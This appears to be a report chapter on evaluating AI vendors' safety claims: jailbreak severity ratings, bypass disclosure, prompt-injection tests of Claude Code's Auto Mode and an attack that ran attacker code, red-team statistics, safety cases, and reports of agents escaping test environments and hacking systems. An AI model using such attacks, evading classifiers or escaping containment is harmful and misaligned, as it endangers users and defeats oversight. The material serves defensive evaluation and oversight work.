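A vendor can privately rate jailbreaks of its own models to decide which to fix first. Self-rating becomes a problem when the vendor uses the result to reassure customers or a government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand red-teaming. The rule that a level can't go down limits understatement only slightly. A vendor that wants a low result can give low scores on the axes, and a single zero for capability gain is enough.

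Competitors also have interests and might exaggerate a finding, as might a researcher whose payment depends on the level it is assigned. Resilient Cyber compares a scale owned by AI developers to the scoring systems that some software vendors run themselves, and would prefer an outside body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets security standards. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author, a founding member of that project, acknowledges the bias.

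Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a cheaper safeguard. The vendor would publish its scoring rubric in enough detail for a specialist to apply, and a researcher who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. The vendor could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. This would leave urgent decisions with the people who can act on them and reveal any pattern of low ratings. The vendor should also publish the score on each axis, since two raters who both arrive at "medium" may have scored the axes very differently.

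Even an honest rating describes only the technique, not the danger to a particular customer. In software security, the US government for years based repair deadlines on CVSS scores, which likewise do not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. According to Resilient Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced that approach with one that takes such circumstances into account.

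A jailbreak rated CJS-2 might be a nuisance in a version of Tern that only answers questions, but it could shut down a ward if Tern can run commands on hospital servers. Each hospital therefore has to adjust the vendor's rating for the systems its own assistant can access. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip this work, as they did with CVSS.

### How researchers can report a bypass

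A person who finds a bypass needs somewhere to report it. In software security, the researcher usually tells the vendor privately, waits a few months for a fix and then publishes the findings. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has passed reports between researchers and vendors since 1988. *From bugs to bypasses*, published by UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre in September 2025, explores how far this disclosure process can work for AI safeguards.

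Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that it had hardly begun to. They compared what the main developers offered.

| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons-related | Bug bounty for accepted applicants | Participants can't disclose even repaired jailbreaks without consent |
| Anthropic, cyber | Open to anyone, for Fable 5 | No payment; publication after coordinating the timing with Anthropic |
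| OpenAI, weapons-related | Bug bounty for accepted applicants | A confidentiality agreement covers all prompts and findings |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | Vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks excluded from vulnerability reporting |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | Bounty programme excludes model issues |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then called xAI) a report of a universal jailbreak, including screenshots of step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

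This is one person's experience, but it is serious. A researcher in that position can stay silent, contact an acquaintance at the company or publish a technique that attackers could use the same day. Testing for harmful outputs can also break a developer's usage policy, and the legal protection vendors give good-faith security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Well-known organisations have more success when they report a bypass, but they cannot be certain of a result. Gleave says developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and decide for themselves when to fix the problems.

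Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's more open cyber channel to the pressure that followed the Fable 5 suspension, an explanation that fits the timing. They suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages developers from acknowledging reports, since a written record might later help someone prove negligence. That is plausible, but a busy or badly organised team could also leave reports unanswered.

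Confidentiality agreements are useful because a working jailbreak is dangerous until the vendor repairs it, but permanent secrecy is harder to justify. The agreements also leave it unclear whether someone who finds a technique that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected developers. This is a sensible compromise, and Anthropic's cyber channel already comes close to it.

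Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its vulnerability programme because repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's repair partly supports them. It took less than three weeks, but it dealt with only one reported technique and also blocked legitimate coding. Even if Google is right about how long repairs take, it would benefit from knowing what to work on, but its feedback buttons have no place for users to explain how the problem arose.

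No developer appears to have replied publicly to the essay. The Forum's November rating system partly provides the shared standards the essay called for, but it neither creates a place to send reports nor limits what confidentiality agreements can cover.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, rate them, warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and pay researchers from a fund that developers supply. It would also publish how long each company takes to fix problems. FAR.AI tests AI systems for developers and governments, so Gleave has a professional interest in how such a system develops. A first version of the reporting part already exists in FLARE-AI, a free tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released in July 2026. It sends reports about AI systems into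 CERT/CC's process, though developers can choose whether to take part.

A clearinghouse might have changed what happened in June. Amazon already had close business ties with Anthropic, so its researchers had a contact there. But there was no neutral body to test the technique, rate it and give the same findings to Anthropic and the government on the same day. Such a body would also hold working jailbreaks for every major model, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. It would need security at least as good as that of the companies it served.

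## Judging a vendor's safety claim

Most buyers will never commission a test like the one for Tern, the invented hospital assistant. They have to judge a product from what the vendor publishes, usually a system card, a blog post and perhaps a summary of a third-party test. Regulators often start from the same material. The procedure below is for judging a single claim, and much of it is looking for what the vendor left out.

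1. Restate the claim so that it could be false, as Tern's specification does. If the vendor won't accept any version that a test could disprove, treat the claim as advertising.
2. Match the claim to the launch configuration by comparing what the testers used with what you would receive.
3. Ask who did the testing, what access they had, how long they spent and how they graded the answers. Ask too whether they depend on the vendor for money or future access.
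4. Look for failures as well as passes. Read past the headline figure, then search for reports by outside researchers.
5. Check the date of the test and list what has changed since.
6. Write down what remains unproved, and decide whether you can accept it.

Some part of a safety claim always remains unproved, so the last step requires most of the judgement. A hospital that can't establish whether Tern resists prompt injection could still buy it and remove its ability to send email. A regulator can't rely on every customer to do that, so it needs stronger evidence about the product itself.

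### A worked example: Claude Code's Auto Mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In Auto Mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the firm Trajectory Labs had tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each and that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), which reported that a targeted attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode ran the attacker's code in 60 to 80% of a small sample of attempts.

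Stated so that a test could disprove it, the first result is that none of these 72 scenarios gets Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, running in Auto Mode, to take an irreversible action that harms the user, such as leaking sensitive data. This is a narrower claim than that Auto Mode stops prompt injection.

The test configuration further limits what the results cover. Trajectory Labs tested the version of Claude Code that was public on 17 July, four weeks before Auto Mode became the default for many customers. It also connected the agents to a browser through its own software, so the test didn't cover the safeguards in Anthropic's browser extension. Anthropic advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model. In late October, Anthropic began extending Auto Mode to most of its Claude apps and noted that the August data applies only to Claude Code.

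Anthropic paid for the test and wrote the public account of it, and Trajectory Labs doesn't appear to have published its own report. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, which strengthens the test because the company couldn't have tuned its products to them. However, the attackers had optimised their methods against Opus 4.7, an older model, while a real intruder would adapt to the product in use.

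The comparison results also make it hard to attribute the zero success rate to Auto Mode. With Auto Mode's checks switched off, the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to zero could easily be chance. The attacks were more effective against GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer switched on. The test is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's models than about Auto Mode's classifier. The comparison with OpenAI was also becoming outdated when it was published, because OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before.

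Further down, Anthropic's announcement also reports failures. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command to approve or reject. They stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Auto Mode stopped 937 (89%). This is a good argument for Auto Mode over tired humans, but Auto Mode's classifier still let through about one dangerous command in nine. Apollo Research separately attacked the classifier with synthetic examples designed to find its weaknesses, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

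Other tests had similar results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a more general benchmark from Gray Swan. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study of an earlier version, used tasks that deliberately left the limits of the agent's permission unclear. It found Auto Mode missed significantly more than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real traffic. A buyer who had read all this in August would have expected a determined attacker to get through sometimes.

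The reported success rate is 0.00%, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5% if all 720 attempts were independent, or about 5% if the ten repeats of each scenario always had the same outcome. The test can't show which limit is closer to the truth, because with no successes there is no variation between repeats to measure.

The evidence for wunderwuzzi's attack comes from far fewer runs. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three successes in five runs for the main attack, and three in five and four in five for two versions of another. With three successes in five, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 23% to 88%, so the sample gives only a very rough estimate of the attack's reliability. But even 23% is more than four times the looser of the two limits.

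The two results are compatible because they involve different attacks. The limits of 0.5% and 5% apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test, and the new one wasn't among them. The new attack may not count as prompt injection. In an update on 30 August, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. On a strict reading, Anthropic's claim about prompt injection still holds, even though a customer's computer would have run hostile code. When buyers restate a claim, they should name the harm they want to prevent ("no outside content can make the agent run an attacker's code") without specifying the technique.

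*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the researcher the behaviour was working as designed. According to Crosley, the company's reasoning is that Auto Mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real protection comes from isolating the agent and restricting its network access. Isolating the agent and restricting its access is sound advice, and the August announcement did warn that Auto Mode doesn't eliminate risk. But "best-effort" is a much more modest claim than a chart showing 0.00%, and a customer should get the more modest claim in writing before relying on the product.

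Both results are now out of date. A release on 1 September narrowed what Auto Mode approves by itself, though Crosley points out that Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that the change would have stopped this attack. Anthropic has also released newer models. It is still unproved whether the current version can resist an attacker who adapts to it. In the meantime, a development team can use Auto Mode by running the agent in a sandbox with few network connections and relying on the classifier only to catch ordinary mistakes, which the evidence suggests it does fairly well.

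### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks evidence that a safeguard works, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open | When it may be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Tern is "secure against misuse" | Whether anyone has tested it | The assistant can do little harm, or the customer's own limits would contain a failure |
| Vendor's own test, with figures | OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra | Whether the requests were easy | Drawing up a shortlist, or comparing versions of one product |
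| Commissioned test, reported by the vendor | Trajectory Labs' test of Auto Mode | What the tester would have added | A failure would be costly, but the customer could recover |
| Independent test with published methods | FAR.AI's leaderboard | Whether the product has changed since | A failure would harm people outside the organisation |
| Independent test, repair and retest | SecureBio's biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra | Attacks that nobody tried | A failure could contribute to severe harm on a large scale |

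The right rank of evidence depends on who a failure would harm. If a hospital gives Tern only to its own security staff, a jailbreak is mainly a danger to other people, because criminals would use it from their own accounts. The hospital itself is more likely to be harmed by false positives, prompt injection and an agent that exceeds its task. It can test for all of these on its own systems, and the results may be more useful to it than an outside laboratory's jailbreak score. A regulator has to care about the criminals' accounts, so it should ask for evidence nearer the bottom of the table.

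The ranking is a guide, and the details of a test can change the order. A vendor's test of the current product, with exact counts and new requests, may be more useful than an independent test of a model that the vendor has since replaced. A retest can also go wrong, as when AISI was due to check OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5 but received a misconfigured version.

Showing that a safeguard fails takes much less evidence than showing that it works. Five runs by one researcher would be very weak evidence that Auto Mode was safe, but three successful attacks in those five runs are enough to show that someone can get through. If a stranger can reproduce a failure in front of the buyer, their credentials hardly matter.

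Buyers also can't yet rely on a label such as "independently audited". For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked projects that would improve AI security. They ranked specifications for top-tier red teaming second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh for importance. Both projects still need to be done. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and audits and could profit from the recommendations. The paper discloses this at length, and the peer reviewers received the disclosure before they began. A buyer could reasonably ask for a similar disclosure in any test report.

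### How much a clean result can prove

Vendors often report that a test found no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that such results can be good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones, and that anyone can calculate the boundary between the two before the test starts.

The calculation compares two possibilities. Either the product gives harmful answers to a share *p* of the test prompts, or it does so half as often. If a test of *n* prompts finds no harmful answers, the odds in favour of the worse possibility are multiplied by

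((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used public test set, has 520 prompts. If *p* is 1%, a clean result cuts the odds of the worse possibility by a factor of about 14. If *p* is 0.1%, it cuts them by a factor of only 1.3, which should hardly change anyone's mind. The table shows how many prompts a clean test needs.

| Harm rate in the worse case | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
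|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts undecided, and thinks approving an unsafe product is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, should use the last column. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit for a test. Under that limit, no fixed set of prompts would be large enough for the rarest harms in the table, so the regulator should ask for a different kind of evidence.

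The eight public test sets that Kaur examined have at most 2,100 prompts, so they can support strong claims only about failures that happen around 1% of the time. They are worse at comparing products. If one product fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, AdvBench has a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each product.

Vendors have often published too little for anyone to do these calculations. In nine documents from AI developers, the latest from May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. That result, for Anthropic's Claude 2, was 4 failures in 328 prompts. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and the document didn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Customers needed that number because they receive individual answers. These documents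 are old, and Anthropic's August announcement is better in this respect because it gives the numbers of scenarios and repeats.

The arithmetic is correct, but the figures depend on which two harm rates the buyer compares. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts when the buyer is distinguishing a 1% harm rate from 0.5%, but only 255 when distinguishing 1% from 0.1%. Buyers should choose the two rates that would lead them to different decisions.

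Kaur argues that above a certain harm rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. For 520 prompts, the crossover comes at about 0.13%. But above about 0.27%, a single failure in 520 prompts is also evidence for the better product, because the worse one would probably have failed more often (about five times, if its rate is 1%). Over most of the range in which the clean result is "stronger", both results therefore favour the better product and neither outweighs the other. Kaur acknowledges this reversal in the body of the paper but not in the abstract. A vendor could quote the abstract to dismiss a researcher's bypass, but that would be wrong, because a reproduced bypass shows that the product can fail in this way, and an attacker who knows the method can use it repeatedly. Kaur accepts that no clean result can show whether a failure is possible.

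Test prompts may also not resemble real use. Kaur found that prompts in two public test sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user requests. But those requests came from ordinary users, so the finding doesn't show how well the test sets match what attackers send.

Kaur treats a whole campaign by a skilled, adaptive attacker as one trial, however many prompts it involves, because each prompt depends on the last. If the testers fail to break a product, the value of that result to a buyer depends on how much more likely they were to break an unsafe product than an acceptable one. Suppose they would break 90% of unsafe products and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the product is unsafe by a factor of nine. If they would instead break 85% of acceptable products, it cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These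 percentages are illustrative, and the rate for acceptable products would be very hard to measure because nobody has a supply of products known to be acceptable.

The percentage for unsafe products is easier to estimate, because testers can try their methods on a product with known weaknesses. FAR.AI in effect did this, since the attacks that failed against Fable 5 had worked well against Grok 4.5. A buyer who hears that experts found nothing should therefore ask which other products the same experts have broken, and how quickly.

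### Safety cases

A buyer or regulator usually has to decide whether several pieces of evidence together justify a claim. A safety case is a structured argument that explicitly links each piece of evidence to the part of the claim it supports. The rail and nuclear industries have used safety cases for decades. In a 2025 example from UK AISI, Clymer and colleagues build one for the misuse safeguards of a hypothetical AI assistant.

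The developer's main claim is that the safeguards keep the risk from misuse low. To support this, a red team first estimates how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many attackers that effort would discourage, and so how much harm the assistant would add. After launch, it keeps testing, updates the estimate and responds before the risk passes an agreed limit.

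Suppose criminals would carry out 5 serious attacks a year with existing tools and 20 with an unprotected Tern, so Tern would add 15. If the safeguards take 40 hours to bypass and attackers give up on 80% of those extra attacks, Tern adds 3 a year. If the agreed limit is 4, the case succeeds. If attackers give up on only 70%, Tern adds 4.5 and the case fails.

The red team measured the 40 hours, but the 80% comes from someone's judgment of how criminals would react to a 40-hour obstacle. Writing the argument out helps mainly because a reader can find this step and challenge it. A system card that listed forty test results with no argument connecting them would rely on the same assumption without stating it.

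The example also shows why a safety case can suddenly fail. If an expert publishes the bypass, it might take 10 minutes instead of 40 hours, and Tern adds nearly 15 attacks a year until the vendor repairs it. A reader should check that the case lists the events that would make it invalid and who must act if one occurs. A long document can also make a weak argument look thorough, so it helps to assign one reviewer to argue that the claim is false.

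Few vendors will write a full safety case for a single customer. A buyer can still ask for a one-page version with the claim, the main steps of the argument, the evidence for each step, and the assumption the vendor is least sure of.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard as a floor

A pass-or-fail standard can save a buyer from examining every product in this detail. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with the July leaderboard, covers the same kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. To meet it, a product's safeguards must stop every known or easily found attack built from a set list of common techniques from reliably getting usable help.

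The standard is more informative about products that fail. Timm and colleagues argue that a failure shows avoidable weakness, because the defences that would prevent it are public and other developers already use them. Their argument is persuasive because two of the four products on the leaderboard showed no universal jailbreaks. The older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed none either, so a vendor can't easily argue that only the newest models could pass.

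A pass means much less than a failure, as Timm and colleagues say. The first version of the test doesn't cover adaptive attacks, prompt injection or wrongful refusals. A buyer can reasonably use the test to reject products, but shouldn't use it to choose among those that pass.

The standard's terms "reliably" and "reasonable" are too vague for a contract, which should set a number, such as the leaderboard's threshold of 75% of the requests in a domain. The contract should also name the version of the standard, because FAR.AI plans to revise it. A supplier that adds filters to an open-weight model should have the model and filters tested together.

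### When the public version leaves out evidence

When a vendor withholds evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the missing material would make the product look better or worse.

In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in this monitoring, which is one of the main safeguards.

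METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic has released more capable models since July, and each one weakens that reason. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. A vendor could truthfully summarise this as "METR agreed that the risk was low", so buyers should read the tester's own words.

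The review concerned misalignment, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's cyber classifiers stop criminals. But the lesson about withheld evidence also applies to claims about those classifiers. If a vendor can't share a full report, it can let an outside reviewer read it and state publicly whether the short version gives a fair impression. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a review that could embarrass it.

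### What the European Commission can demand

Private buyers have to negotiate for access, but the European Commission can use the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

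The Commission may soon make the first major use of its powers under the Act. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was already asking both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could examine the product that customers receive but not the earlier experiments, where some of the most worrying behaviour has appeared.

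A buyer should ask whether the Commission has evaluated the exact model in the product, and what the vendor may disclose about the result. The Commission has the power to evaluate a model but may not have used it, and a vendor that advertises its product as "compliant with the AI Act" hasn't shown that anyone tried to bypass its safeguards. The Commission's powers also matter for continuity, because it could interrupt a European customer's access, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June.

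### Terms for the contract

A large customer can negotiate most of the following terms, and a small one can at least ask which ones the vendor already offers. The time limits are suggestions.

- **Claim.** The contract states the safety claim in a form that a test could disprove, and names the attacker, the harm and the launch configuration.
- **Test reports.** For every outside test it quotes, the vendor supplies the tester's own report, with the numbers of scenarios, repeats and failures, the hours spent, and the tester's financial interests.
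- **Withheld evidence.** If the vendor can't share a full report, an independent reviewer reads it and confirms that the summary is fair.
- **Minimum standard.** The product passes a named version of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, or an equivalent test, at a stated threshold.
- **Changes.** The vendor gives notice before it changes the model, filters or settings, and reruns an agreed set of prohibited and harmless requests afterwards.
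- **Bypasses.** The vendor tells the customer about any confirmed serious bypass within two days, and again after the retest.
- **Right to test.** The customer may test its own deployment, or hire someone to do it, and may publish the scores after giving the vendor 30 days to make repairs.
- **Exit.** The customer may leave without penalty if the product fails a retest or the vendor withdraws the claim.
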